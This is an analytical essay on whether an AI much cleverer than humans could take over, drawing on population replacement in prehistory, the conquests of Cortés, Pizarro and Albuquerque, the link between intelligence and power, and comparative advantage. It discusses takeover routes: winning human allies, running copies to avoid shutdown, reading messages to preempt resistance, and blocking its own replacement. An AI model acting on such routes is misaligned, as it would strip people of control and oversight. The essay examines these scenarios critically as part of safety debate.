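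Foragers also persisted where the land didn't suit the farmers. Olalde's team studied 112 people from the wetlands and river valleys of the Netherlands, Belgium and western Germany, where about half of people's ancestry still came from foragers three thousand years after that share had fallen in most of Europe. All 43 of the early and middle Neolithic men they examined carried male lineages common among foragers, while 50 of 71 maternal lineages came from farmers. This is probably because forager communities took in farming women, who brought their knowledge with them. These communities kept hunting and fishing and added some farming, because the local marshes were poor for crops but full of game and fish.

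Farmers could displace foragers just by multiplying faster, even if they were no cleverer or better fed. At the growth rates Hanson gives, a farming population increases 47-fold in 5,000 years, while a foraging population grows by about 1 per cent. Hanson knew that farmers had spread in this way, and wrote in *IEEE Spectrum* that their communities quickly made up most of the world's population. But the European figures are a problem for his trend, because a replacement of 70 to 100 per cent overlaps with the extent to which Neanderthals were replaced. He could answer that people in several parts of the world invented farming independently, so no single group of farmers replaced everyone else. Even so, sharing a species and a capacity for language gave Europe's foragers much less protection than his argument about shared information would suggest.

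### Replacement without a new growth mode

The farmers who built Stonehenge in Britain later lost their place to newcomers who also farmed. From about 2450 BC, people in Britain began burying their dead with bell-shaped pots called beakers, archery equipment, and copper and gold objects. *The return of the Beaker Folk?* (Armit and Reich, 2021) reports that none of 51 earlier Britons had any ancestry from the herders of the Eurasian steppe, north of the Black Sea. All 37 people sampled from Beaker graves had a lot of it, as did all 67 from the following centuries. The newcomers replaced 93 per cent of Britain's gene pool.

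Beaker graves are easy to recognise, so archaeologists may have sampled too many migrants. But that isn't the whole explanation, because the older ancestry didn't come back later, as it should have if a few migrants had merged into a large local population. Locals may still have survived alongside the newcomers for centuries without showing up in the data, because they often cremated their dead, which leaves little DNA.

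Armit and Reich point out that there are no known mass graves or battle sites from the period, and no rise in violent injuries. Britain may already have been half empty. Cereal growing fell sharply around 3350 BC and again around 2850 BC, and it stayed very low until the newcomers appeared. Newcomers can also replace a population without a war if they raise more children. If they made up a fifth of the population in 2450 BC and raised a third more children than locals did in each 25-year generation, their descendants would make up 93 per cent by 2100 BC. This calculation leaves out intermarriage and further immigration, both of which certainly happened.

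These newcomers belonged to the same growth mode as the people they replaced. *Population discontinuity in the Paris Basin* reports a similar case from a few centuries earlier, when farmers from southern France and Iberia largely replaced the people who had built a tomb near Paris. The study links this change to a wider decline in population. Hanson's claim concerns only transitions between growth modes, so these cases don't contradict it. But they show that almost complete displacement can happen without such a transition, and that the winners' lead may matter less than how weak the other side already was.

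| Place and time | What arrived | Ancestry left from earlier inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Europe and western Asia, about 40,000 years ago | Modern humans | 1–3% (in living people outside Africa) |
| Central Anatolia, by about 8300 BC | Farming, with few migrants | 80–90% |
| Most of Europe, 6500–4000 BC | Farmers | 0–30% |
| Lower Rhine and Meuse, until about 2500 BC | Some farmers, mostly women | About 50% |
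| Britain, from about 2450 BC | Beaker users | 0–10% |

Migrants who came alone had a different fate. Olalde and colleagues describe a man buried in the north of Holland between 2850 and 2570 BC. His Y chromosome, which passes from father to son, came from migrants of steppe descent, but at least 84 per cent of his ancestry was local. One of his forefathers had evidently come from the east, and later generations had children with local people until little of that man's ancestry was left. After 2500 BC, men and women of steppe descent arrived in the region together and replaced more than 80 per cent of the local ancestry. The local community had absorbed the lone migrant, as the individual comparison would predict, but could not do the same when a whole population arrived.

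### Britain, Western Europe and everyone else

Hanson's example from the industrial transition concerns economic gains rather than ancestry. He says Britain gained little on its neighbours, but Western Europe gained a good deal on outsiders. Estimates by the economic historian Angus Maddison support both claims. Between 1820 and 1913, income per person roughly tripled in Britain, France and Germany, rose by about a quarter in India and fell slightly in China. Britain was about 50 per cent richer than France in 1820 and about 40 per cent richer in 1913, while its income per person grew from about three times India's to about seven times. The figures for Asia are rough, and the comparison misses any gains Britain made in the decades between its industrial takeoff and 1820.

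Britain's neighbours could buy British machines, hire British engineers and build their own factories. Japan did the same from the 1870s and was strong enough to defeat Russia in 1905. Europeans did not replace the populations of India and China either. Measured by ancestry, the industrial transition looks milder than the arrival of farming in Europe, at least for large and settled societies. It was not mild in Tasmania, where British colonists arrived in 1803. By about 1848, the island's government had only a few dozen of its original people left in its custody, although many Tasmanians today descend from others who survived elsewhere.

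Neither income nor ancestry measures political control, which is closer to what dominance means. By 1913 Britain ruled India, which had about seven times as many people, and European states had divided up most of Africa. No group of early farmers had governed so much of the world. Hanson's trend therefore holds for how many people the winners replaced, but not for how many they ruled. His example also doesn't show where most people would stand in a transition driven by AI. They might be like France, which soon had its own factories, or like India, which got railways but lost control of its government.

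### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In all these cases the winners were large populations. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at AI Impacts, looked for cases in which a small group quickly took over a large society. His *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020) uses three conquerors of the early sixteenth century to argue that an AI could take over without first being stronger than the rest of the world combined.

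Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon, facing an Aztec empire of several million people. He gained allies among peoples who resented Aztec rule, took the emperor hostage in his own palace, and defeated a larger Spanish force that had come to arrest him. An uprising drove him out of the capital, but he returned with an army of allies, and the city fell in 1521. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, during a civil war and an epidemic. He kidnapped the emperor at a meeting and ruled through him, and later through puppet rulers, though the Spanish needed another forty years to complete their control.

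Between 1506 and 1513, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean to control its trade, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. His case matters most to the argument because his opponents also had guns, and in several battles had more than he did, and because neither plague nor civil war helped him.

Kokotajlo thinks better weapons were necessary but not sufficient. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He suggests that the Europeans' other advantage was experience, since they had dealt with unfamiliar societies before and had learned what they could get away with. He concludes that an AI might need only a modest lead in technology and cunning. It could begin by advising one human faction against another and end up in charge of both.

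### What the critics say

Readers objected that disease was the main reason the conquistadors succeeded. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached Mexico only after Cortés had taken the emperor hostage, that it killed his allies as well as his enemies, and that it played no part in Afonso's success. He then wrote down predictions about what he would find in a long nineteenth-century history of both conquests, and checked them afterwards. In *predictions questions about conquistadors*, he concludes that Cortés had a better than 10 per cent chance of winning without the disease, and possibly better than 50 per cent. He scored the predictions himself, and the vague ones left room for judgement.

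He has also argued that the Spanish would have been hopelessly outnumbered even if nine in ten of the local people had died. After such a loss, an empire of 5 million would still have had 1,000 people for every man who landed with Cortés. But the argument assumes that a society's strength falls only in proportion to its population. If the dead include most of the generals, officials and farmers, the survivors may be unable to field an army. This objection is stronger for Peru than for Mexico, because in Peru an epidemic seems to have killed the emperor and set off the war between his sons.

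Historians give stronger reasons to doubt that a few hundred men won these wars. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors at the final siege, so roughly 99 per cent of his army was not Spanish. The historian Matthew Restall emphasises that the peoples of Mexico were rivals who wanted allies against one another. To Tlaxcala, a state the Aztecs had long fought, the Spanish were useful newcomers in a local war. Afterwards, the Spanish left most local rulers in place and collected the tribute that people had been paying to the Aztecs.

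A reader who drew on Restall and on J. C. Sharman's *Empires of the Weak* added that the Portuguese in India held only some disputed coastal territory and were one minor power among many. They achieved little in China or Japan. The Spanish had much more trouble with the Maya, who had no single empire to capture. On this view, the claim that Europeans conquered the world is true of 1900 but not of 1600.

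Kokotajlo accepts most of these facts but thinks the word "conquest" still fits. If the Spanish didn't conquer the Aztecs, he says, then Alexander didn't conquer Persia. He focuses on when the losing side misses its last realistic chance to throw the winner out, which may happen long before the winner controls daily life and may go unnoticed at the time. This is a good reply for Mexico, where no revolt removed the Spanish for three hundred years. It works less well for the Indian Ocean, where rivals pushed the Portuguese out of many of their ports during the following century.

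In his talk *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory brings more local allies for the next fight. This is more plausible than 500 men beating millions by themselves, but it makes the conquest a precedent for takeover with local help. Cortés needed tens of thousands of people who believed they would gain by helping him. An AI that took the same route would also need human helpers, and they could refuse. The Tlaxcalans had no reason to refuse, because they could not know that their smallest ally would end up ruling them.

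None of the three commanders ended up ruling what he had taken. The Spanish crown removed Cortés from the government of Mexico within a few years and later sent a viceroy. Other Spaniards murdered Pizarro in 1541, and Afonso's rivals at court had him replaced. Each depended on a society that could restrain him even while it was overwhelming others. The individual comparison correctly describes Cortés's position within Spanish society, but Spain's power over him did not protect the Aztecs.

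### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo's examples may be unrepresentative, because stories about conquest tend to be about the ones that worked. He anticipated this objection and answered that three great conquests by people from one small corner of Europe, within a few decades, can't be a coincidence, and that he had predicted a third case before he looked for one and found Afonso. But he was looking for successes. When asked at his talk about failures, he guessed that six to twelve expeditions had wandered around the Americas and starved. With his two American successes, that would be a success rate of 14 to 25 per cent.

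Spanish and Portuguese expeditions sometimes failed. Pánfilo de Narváez, who had led the force sent to arrest Cortés, took about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and four survived. Afonso attacked Aden, the port near the entrance to the Red Sea, in 1513 but could not take it. In 1578 a Moroccan army destroyed a Portuguese force many times larger than Afonso's, and the king of Portugal died in the battle. The Moroccans had fought the Portuguese for generations, which fits Kokotajlo's view that experience mattered and suggests that the advantage fades once the other side has experience too.

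The same problem affects ancient DNA research, though less severely. A study that finds 93 per cent replacement attracts more attention than one that finds little change, and the evidence comes disproportionately from Europe. For most of history, most neighbouring peoples have traded, intermarried or fought without either replacing the other, so an estimate of the chance of displacement based on the famous cases would be far too high.

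This weakens claims about how often small groups win much more than claims that they can win. Kokotajlo said only that it is "occasionally possible", which one clear case is enough to show. Even a low success rate isn't very reassuring if there are many attempts. If ten independent attempts each have a one in ten chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. Real attempts would not be independent, because both sides learn. Pizarro interviewed Cortés before his own expedition, while the Incas had heard nothing of what had happened to the Aztecs. Today, if an AI tried to take over and failed, both people and the next AI would probably hear about it, unless the attempt went unnoticed.

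## Why no individual rules a society, and how much power intelligence buys

When the Spanish crown removed Cortés from the government of Mexico, he could have stayed in power only if enough of the Spaniards there had sided with him against the king. Most powerful people are similarly limited to what enough others will help them do, or at least won't stop.

The individual comparison relies on this kind of restraint. It also relies on the measurable claim that being cleverer than other people does little to help anyone overcome that restraint.

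### What keeps one person in check

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that people are roughly equal in what matters most for politics, the ability to kill one another. The weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth, since even the strongest has to sleep, or by joining with others who feel threatened. Hobbes thought people were even more equal in mind than in body, because prudence comes from experience, "which equal time equally bestows on all men."

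In *Hierarchy in the Forest* (1999), the anthropologist Christopher Boehm described how such alliances work in practice. Chimpanzee groups have a dominant male, while nomadic human foragers usually have no chief who can give orders. Boehm argued that this is because foragers combine against anyone who starts to behave like a chief. They begin by mocking or ignoring him, and if that fails they shun him, move away or kill him. The anthropologist Richard Lee found that the !Kung of the Kalahari belittled the meat a successful hunter brought home so that he wouldn't start to think of himself as a chief. Lee also recorded that after one man had killed several people, members of a camp ambushed him together and shot him with poisoned arrows.

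Boehm thought weapons helped keep foragers equal, because a poisoned arrow does the same damage whoever shoots it. His evidence shows that a group without police or laws can restrain its strongest member. But it comes mostly from recent foragers, many of whom lived near farmers or colonial governments, so it may not show how people lived 50,000 years ago.

Uniting against a would-be ruler is much easier in a camp of thirty people, who can all talk it over in an evening, than in a country. Large societies have had many kings and dictators, and some came close to dominating everyone else in the country. But a dictator needs officers to arrest his opponents and officials to collect his taxes, and these are also the people most likely to remove him. The political scientist Milan Svolik studied 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed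 205 of them in coups, while popular uprisings removed 32.

A dictator can last for decades even if most of his officers would like him gone. An officer who wants to act has to guess whether the others would join him, and he may be killed if he guesses wrong. So each officer obeys because he expects the rest to obey. Rulers encourage this by banning meetings and paying informers. Hobbes was right that an alliance can kill the strongest person, but its members first have to find out who else is willing to join.

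### How clever the powerful are

An unusually clever person may still be better at winning allies. Grace looked at earnings and elected office to see whether intelligence brings power.

She wrote that somebody with an IQ of 130 can expect to earn very roughly $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than somebody with an average IQ of 100. Her range matches one that the economist Jay Zagorsky published in 2007, from a survey that followed thousands of Americans from their youth into their forties. Each extra IQ point went with about $202 to $616 more income a year, or $6,060 to $18,480 for 30 points. Zagorsky also looked at wealth, which is probably closer to power than a salary is, and found no clear link with IQ once he allowed for other differences between people.

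Grace also says that elected representatives are smarter than average, but only slightly. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) has unusually good data on this, because Sweden used to test nearly all young men for military service. The test scored general intelligence from 1 to 9, and the average score was 5.1. Men who later won seats on local councils averaged 6.0, about half a standard deviation above the population (one standard deviation is 15 points on an IQ scale). Mayors were 0.68 standard deviations above the population and members of parliament about 0.84, so the average MP scored higher than roughly 80 per cent of men.

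"Slight" is a fair description of the councillors' advantage but understates the MPs', because a modest rise in a group's average greatly increases its share of very high scores. If MPs' scores are spread out as much as everyone else's, about 12 per cent of MPs have an IQ above 130, compared with 2.3 per cent of the population. Someone with an IQ above 130 would then be about five times as likely as the average adult to sit in parliament. But because Sweden has only 349 MPs, their chance would still be only about 1 in 4,000, compared with about 1 in 21,000 for the average adult.

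Intelligence seems to help people get elected, and family privilege doesn't seem to fully explain why. Dal Bó and colleagues compared elected politicians with their own siblings and found a gap in intelligence 70 per cent as large as the gap between politicians and the population. But intelligence isn't what most distinguishes politicians from other professionals.

| Group in Sweden, 2011 | Intelligence (1–9) | Leadership (1–9) | Average earnings (kronor) |
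|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 6.5 | 640,000 |
| Economists at universities | 7.0 | 5.9 | 530,000 |
| Political scientists at universities | 6.8 | 5.8 | 513,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 6.5 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 6.8 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 6.6 | 802,000 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 6.4 | 679,000 |
| Local councillors | 5.9 | 5.8 | 379,000 |

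Political scientists score higher than politicians on intelligence, and doctors score highest of the groups compared. Chief executives and MPs score highest on leadership, which army psychologists rated in an interview based on traits such as emotional stability and social maturity.

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, used the same military tests to study 1.3 million Swedish men, about 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. At 18, the median chief executive of a large company (one with assets of at least $1.3 billion) had scored higher than 83 per cent of men on intelligence, equivalent to an IQ of about 114, and higher than 92 per cent on the psychologists' rating. He was also taller than 74 per cent. An extra centimetre of height increased the predicted chance of becoming a chief executive about as much as an extra 0.9 of an IQ point.

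These traits account for little of chief executives' higher pay. Chief executives of large companies earned about 12.5 times as much as people outside the professions in the study. Adams and colleagues estimate that men with the same intelligence, psychologists' rating and height would typically earn about 1.3 times as much as that group, leaving a further factor of 9.7 unexplained. More than 60,000 men had a better combination of the three traits than the median large-company chief executive. A third of them had gone into management, so talented people's preference for other professions, such as medicine, cannot be the whole explanation.

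Adams and colleagues conclude that the traits seem necessary but not sufficient for reaching the top. They suggest that experience, connections and luck may account for the rest, though they didn't measure those.

### Whether the effect fades at the top

Intelligence may matter less as people get richer. Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, studied 59,000 Swedish men and found that average intelligence rises with wages up to about €60,000 a year. Above that, it stays at about one standard deviation above the population average, and the top 1 per cent of earners score slightly lower than the people just below them. According to Fortune (2023), the researchers saw no evidence that people with extraordinary wages deserve them more than people who earn half as much.

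Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, looked for the same plateau in military data on Finnish men, but found that the relation between earnings and intelligence gets steeper near the top. He couldn't explain the difference, although he had counted business income as well as wages. Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) found the same steepening in both Finland and Norway, using data on over 350,000 men from each country. Marginal Revolution's *IQ matters more at the very top* (2024) quotes their finding that the top 1 per cent of earners score about one standard deviation above men with median earnings, and that very low scores are almost absent among them.

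The plateau probably doesn't hold generally, and it may not even describe Sweden well, since Adams and colleagues found that pay among Swedish chief executives keeps rising with ability. Both sides put top earners about one standard deviation above ordinary men in ability, and they disagree more about the shape of the curve relating pay to ability. The shape matters for AI because a steepening curve is some reason to think that intelligence beyond the human range would bring more than the averages suggest.

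These averages also describe how clever rich people are, whereas the argument about AI depends on how rich or powerful clever people become. In Terviö's Finnish data, earnings rise with ability all the way up, and again rise more steeply near the top. Men in the top 1 per cent for intelligence were many times more likely than other men to be among the top 1 per cent of all wage earners, but they were in that group in only 11 per cent of the years he observed.

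Income is not the same as control over other people, and a welfare state such as Sweden may narrow income gaps. Grace notes that people who become very successful through cleverness often do so by displaying it, as novelists and comedians do. Scientists and engineers, who use their intelligence to make decisions about the world, become extremely rich less often. She thinks this might be because of which fields happen to reward only a few winners, but if intelligence helped greatly with strategy, one would expect using it that way to pay at least as well as displaying it.

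Part of the explanation may be that one mind adds little to a large project. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took a hundred thousand people several years. Grace notes that adding John von Neumann, one of the cleverest scientists in history, "did not reduce it to an afternoon". She makes an exception for work where only the best single performance counts. If the best mathematician can solve problems only up to difficulty level 9, then human society can't solve a level 10 problem either. The first AI to solve one would be only slightly better than the best mathematician, but it would surpass all of humanity in that respect.

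### Whether people differ enough to tell

The main objection to this evidence is that humans are too alike in intelligence. In a 2008 blog post, "My Childhood Role Model", Yudkowsky complained that people picture intelligence as a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He thought the line should start with a mouse, pass through a chimpanzee, reach the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point, and continue far beyond them. Vinding quotes a version with numbers, in which a rat scores 30, a chimpanzee 60, the village idiot 90 and Einstein 100, while a future AI might score hundreds more. On that scale, the chief executives and politicians in these studies all fall between 90 and 100.

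Yudkowsky had a biological reason for placing people so close together on a scale of intelligence. A complicated organ such as the brain needs many genes that work together. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation, so a complicated design can evolve only if nearly everyone carries nearly all of its parts. People can differ in how well the parts work, but Einstein had no major piece of brain machinery that other people lack, whereas an AI could have one.

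The statistics can't be extended to such a case. At Zagorsky's higher rate of $616 a point, an AI with an IQ of 1,000 would earn about $554,000 a year more than an average person, roughly what a successful surgeon makes. That estimate isn't credible, because it extends a straight line fitted to ordinary Americans far beyond any of them. An IQ of 1,000 is also meaningless, because IQ scores rank people against one another, and the highest rank among eight billion people corresponds to a score of about 195.

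Grace replies that humans are not nearly identical in what they can do, and uses chess as her example. Chess players have Elo ratings, which predict results from the difference between two players. If a player is *d* points below an opponent, the expected score per game (counting a win as 1 and a draw as a half) is

1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Grace puts the gap between the best and worst human chess players at about 2,000 rating points, at which the weaker player would expect to score one point in 100,000 games. She adds that computers reached amateur level in the 1950s but took until 1997 to beat the world champion. Vinding makes the same argument in more detail. He gives an early beginner a rating of about 300 and the best human ever 2,882, and cites estimates that perfect play would rate around 3,600. The gap between the beginner and the best human would then be more than three times the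 gap between the best human and perfect play.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that human performance covers a narrow range, but a weaker one to Yudkowsky, partly because of Grace's own figures. Her estimate of the gap below the human range comes from rough guesses on an online chess forum, which put an amateur between 400 and 2,800 points above random moves. The human range is five times as wide as that gap if the gap is 400 points, but narrower than it if the gap is 2,800. Random play is also a poor substitute for a chimpanzee, which can't learn the rules.

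Most of the spread in chess skill comes from practice. A beginner and a champion have much the same kind of brain, but the champion has spent twenty years studying openings. A wide range of chess skill is thus consistent with Yudkowsky's claim that the brains themselves span a narrow range. Computers took forty years to cross that range of skill, but this may reflect the speed of hardware and research more than the width of the range. Go programs went from strong amateur play to beating one of the world's best players in about four years.

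Even if the range of human skill is wide, chess isn't very reassuring. Vinding puts the gap between the best human and perfect play at 700 rating points, and at that gap the weaker side would score less than 2 per cent on average. When only skill counts, a moderate advantage in it is nearly always decisive. In ordinary life people can resist a cleverer opponent because much else counts too. A grandmaster who gives up a queen at the start will usually lose a slow game to a strong club player, and in politics the cleverer side may begin without money, votes or an army. The opponents can also bring in allies or refuse to play, which the rules of chess don't allow.

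Outside games, the value of a large advantage in intelligence depends on how much room there is to improve on human performance. Grace thinks there is little room in some tasks. A better designer can't make a fork twice as useful, and even an extremely clever forecaster probably can't predict the weather much further ahead, because small errors grow too quickly. She expects more room in contests, where it is enough to be better than the other side, and in work limited by how fast somebody can think. Persuasion and war are contests, so the limits on tasks like fork design offer little reassurance about AI dominance.

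The Nordic studies are therefore decent evidence about an AI that is somewhat cleverer than the cleverest person and otherwise in a similar position, but they provide little evidence about an AI as far above people as people are above chimpanzees. Chess doesn't provide the missing evidence, because it leaves out nearly everything that stops clever people from ruling.

### Which checks would bind an AI

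Hobbes assumed that people are nearly equal in strength, unlike the much weaker creatures that David Hume later imagined living beside humans. Hobbes also assumed that people have bodies. A tyrant has only one body, which needs sleep and can be poisoned. An AI system doesn't sleep, and if copies run in several places, destroying one may achieve little. People can switch an AI off as long as they control every machine it runs on, but they have to know where those machines are.

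Death is another check on rulers that depends on the body. The cruellest dictators have all died, and many of their regimes softened or collapsed afterwards. Stalin's successors began releasing prisoners within weeks of his death in 1953. An AI has no natural lifespan. Developers often replace their models, but they choose to, and an AI that had taken control could stop them.

A human ruler also has limited time. He can't read every report or watch every general, so he has to delegate to people with their own ambitions, and in Svolik's data such people were the main danger to rulers. A system that could supervise thousands of officials at once would need fewer deputies. Hobbes's remark about prudence also fails for AI. Equal time gives people roughly equal experience, but an AI that holds a million conversations in a day gets far more experience than any person could in that time.

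Other checks would limit an AI at least as much as a person. It can't vote, hold office or own property in its own name, and Grace points out that these disadvantages could keep even a very capable system from gathering power. It could pay or persuade a human to act for it, but then it would depend on that person. Grace adds that AI systems make poor employees in one respect, because nobody understands them well enough to be sure what they want. An employer with an important job to fill may prefer a less able worker whose motives are easier to judge. AI also still needs people to build its machines and supply them with electricity, and it would still face limits on how well the weather can be predicted.

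An alliance of weaker parties could also still work against an AI, since people can use other AI systems as tools. Grace argues that we should compare an independent AI with humans who have the best available software, and that the gap between them might be small for large, unhurried decisions. Such tools could do for people what poisoned arrows did for the weaker men in a foraging camp, as long as the tools act in their users' interests.

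But each of these checks requires people to keep refusing something. Grace imagines AI systems that have no rights or money but speak so movingly about their suffering that there is a constant risk of people willingly handing them power. People who want to restrain an AI also have to find one another, as a dictator's officers do. The foragers could talk about a bully while he was out hunting, but people today might have to organize by phone and email. An AI that could read their messages would know who was willing to join before the organizers did.

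## Whether the stronger party needs the weaker

Hobbes thought people were roughly equal in strength. A century later, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), the philosopher David Hume imagined a species living among humans that could reason, but was so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. He concluded that the "laws of humanity" would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but that we would owe them no justice. In *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, Zagorac interprets the passage to mean that justice requires a rough equality of power.

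Hume mostly used "justice" to mean rules about property and promises. He thought people keep such rules because they benefit from them, and humans would gain nothing by promising to respect the creatures' property when they could take it whenever they liked. The creatures would know this. *Hume on Resentment* points out that they are rational, so they could obey orders, hand over their possessions and resent it. Hume thought humans already stand in this position towards animals. He added that Europeans' superiority over Native Americans had tempted them to imagine that they stood in the same position towards those peoples, and to abandon even humane restraint.

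The passage suggests that a strong party may bargain with a weak one because the weak party can retaliate, or because it has something to offer that the strong party can't easily get by force. Having something to offer is poor protection by itself, since slave owners took other people's labour by force for thousands of years. Force works less well when the work is hard to supervise. An overseer can weigh the cotton a man has picked, but can't tell whether an engineer is keeping a good idea to himself.

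### Trading with someone who is worse at everything

A weaker party can have something to offer even if the stronger one does everything better. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) gives the example of a tax lawyer who bills her clients $1,000 an hour. She could do her own tax return in half an hour, while an accountant would take an hour and charge $300. But half an hour of her time is worth $500, so she saves $200 by hiring the accountant. Economists say the accountant has a comparative advantage in doing the return, because the accountant gives up less than the lawyer would by spending time on it.

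The same can be true of a machine and a person. Suppose, with invented figures, that both can repair computers and design products to sell.

| | Designs per hour | Repairs per hour | Designs given up for each repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The machine's computers need 20 repairs a day, and both parties work for ten hours. On its own, the machine spends two hours on repairs and makes 160 designs in the other eight. The person alone makes 10 designs. Suppose the person does all the repairs in exchange for one design each. The machine makes 200 designs, gives the person 20 and keeps 180. Both end the day with more designs than they would have alone, even though the machine is five times as fast at repairs and twenty times as fast at design.

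### What the weaker party costs to keep

That calculation leaves out the person's food and housing. The person lives on some land and uses some electricity, and the machine may have its own use for both. Suppose they would run a second machine for a quarter of the day. The two machines would then have 12.5 working hours between them, spend two on repairs and make 210 designs in the rest. That is 30 more than the first machine kept by trading, so seizing the land pays if the fight costs less than 30 designs a day. In general, seizing pays better than trading when

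value of the resources − cost of taking them > gain from trade

In the example, the resources are worth 50 designs a day and the gain from trade is 20. If the machine could take the resources without any loss, it would gain more by taking them than by trading whenever they could run a second machine for more than a tenth of the day. If machines became twice as fast at both jobs, that threshold would fall to a twentieth, because the resources would be worth twice as many designs while the gain from trade stayed at 20.

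Salib and Goldstein are more hopeful, arguing that trade with humans gets more valuable as an AI becomes more capable, because its time is worth more. That is true if the AI mainly improves at whatever it values most. In the example, a machine that improved only at design would have more reason to keep trading, but the person could never save it more than two hours out of ten. Once the land could run a second machine for more than a fifth of the day, no improvement at design would make trade the better choice.

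Salib and Goldstein accept that a lot depends on what the AI is short of. If it is short of computer chips, supporting people uses little of what it needs, because they don't need chips to live, and it can't use their land to run more machines without more chips. If it is short of energy, it has a reason to cut off people's supply. They suggest that a powerful AI might solve an energy shortage by developing fusion power, leaving it short of chips. But an AI that can build fusion plants can presumably build chip factories too, so it is hard to predict which shortage would remain.

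Some people hope that a superintelligence would leave humans alone because humans need so little. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the same share of a $170 billion fortune would be $77. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes Yudkowsky's reply that comparative advantage doesn't imply that Earth can produce more with this sunlight than the superintelligence could. The superintelligence might still spare the sunlight out of kindness, but humans would then be relying on Hume's "gentle usage" rather than on trade.

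### Working horses after the engine

Horses are an example of workers whose labor stopped being worth the cost of keeping them. The economic historian Gregory Clark, in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), reports that the number of working horses in England peaked at 3.25 million in 1901 and had fallen below 2 million by 1924. In the United States, the number of horses and mules peaked at about 26 million in the late 1910s and was about 3 million by 1960. Clark notes that every horse could always have kept its job at some wage, but that wage would not have paid for its feed. American horses and mules had been eating the crops from roughly a quarter of the country's cropland. A farmer who bought a tractor could use that land to grow food for sale.

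The number of horses in England kept rising for seventy years after the railway between Liverpool and Manchester opened in 1830. Trains took over long-distance haulage, but they also carried far more goods than wagons had, and horses pulled those goods to and from the stations. Horses became redundant only when engines were small enough to do that work too. Strong demand for human workers in the early years of AI would therefore be weak evidence that the demand will last.

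*On Comparative Advantage and AGI* argues that no law of economics guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level. A reply to *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* adds that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee enough to eat even now, since about a billion people in Africa can't afford a healthy diet. In the comments on *What About the Horses*, one reader likes the idea that staying alive imposes a biological minimum wage. The economist Ben Golub had objected that this is a cost and not a minimum wage. He is correct, but a horse that earns less than its food costs will starve whichever term is used.

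*What About the Horses* argues that people will do better than horses did, because engines could replace horses almost completely, while people and AI are good at different things. Unlike horses, people can also use better tools. They also own the AI systems and will spend some of the profits on things other people make.

The argument about tools may fail. *Wages Under Superintelligence* supposes that AI gets more out of every machine and building than a human worker could. Investors would then put their money into equipment for AI, and people might be unable to afford tools, which would leave them with whatever they could earn with their bare hands. Owning shares in an AI company is a better protection, since a shareholder doesn't need a wage. But many people own no shares, and the protection lasts only as long as somebody can enforce property law against the AI systems. Hume's creatures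 had possessions too, but they couldn't stop the stronger party from taking them.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Grace (2023), in *We don't trade with ants*, disputes the common argument that a powerful AI wouldn't trade with humans, just as humans don't trade with ants. Grace thinks ants could do useful work for people, such as cleaning the insides of pipes, chasing pests off crops or checking inside a wall for smoke. People can't get these services by force, which only lets them kill the ants and take back some crumbs.

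Grace guesses that $5 a day would hire a million ants, since they eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost around $3 in sugar. A colony of meat ants can strip about 70 grams a day from a carcass, and she thinks less food than that falls on the floor of a small cafeteria. The colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, while human cleaners in the United States charge about $35 an hour.

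She concludes that people don't trade with ants because they can't communicate with them. Nobody can tell ants what to do or promise to pay them, and an ant may not remember a deal for five minutes. Even a simple message would help, such as an offer to put honey in the garden if the ants leave the house. AI systems can already talk to people, so this obstacle wouldn't stop them from trading with us.

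Grace's explanation is convincing for ants, but the example of horses makes it less reassuring. People could tell a horse where to go and reward it for going, and they stopped employing horses anyway. Grace acknowledges that ants can do many things people can't, whereas AI systems may eventually do everything people can. She expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while. One reader replied that humans are the best tool for very few goals, so an AI that kept people only because they were useful would eventually replace them. Another answered that AI can't yet do anything without humans, and that nobody had explained how it would stop depending on them.

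Her simplest deals are also not very attractive to the ants. An offer to spare them if they leave the house is more like an eviction than a sale. Gorillas might accept a similar offer if people could explain it to them, but people would still decide where gorillas live.

### Cooperation without a contract

Different species sometimes cooperate without negotiating. Biologists call this mutualism when both benefit. People feed the bacteria in their guts, and the bacteria help digest the food. Salib and Goldstein mention cleaner fish, which swim into the mouths of predators to eat the debris on their teeth. A predator could swallow the cleaner, but it would get one small meal and lose a service it needs again and again.

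Cleaner fish treat their clients much as Hume would have predicted. They prefer eating the mucus on a client's skin to eating its parasites, and the biologists Redouan Bshary and Alexandra Grutter found that cleaners bite harmless clients for mucus more often than they bite predators, which could eat them.

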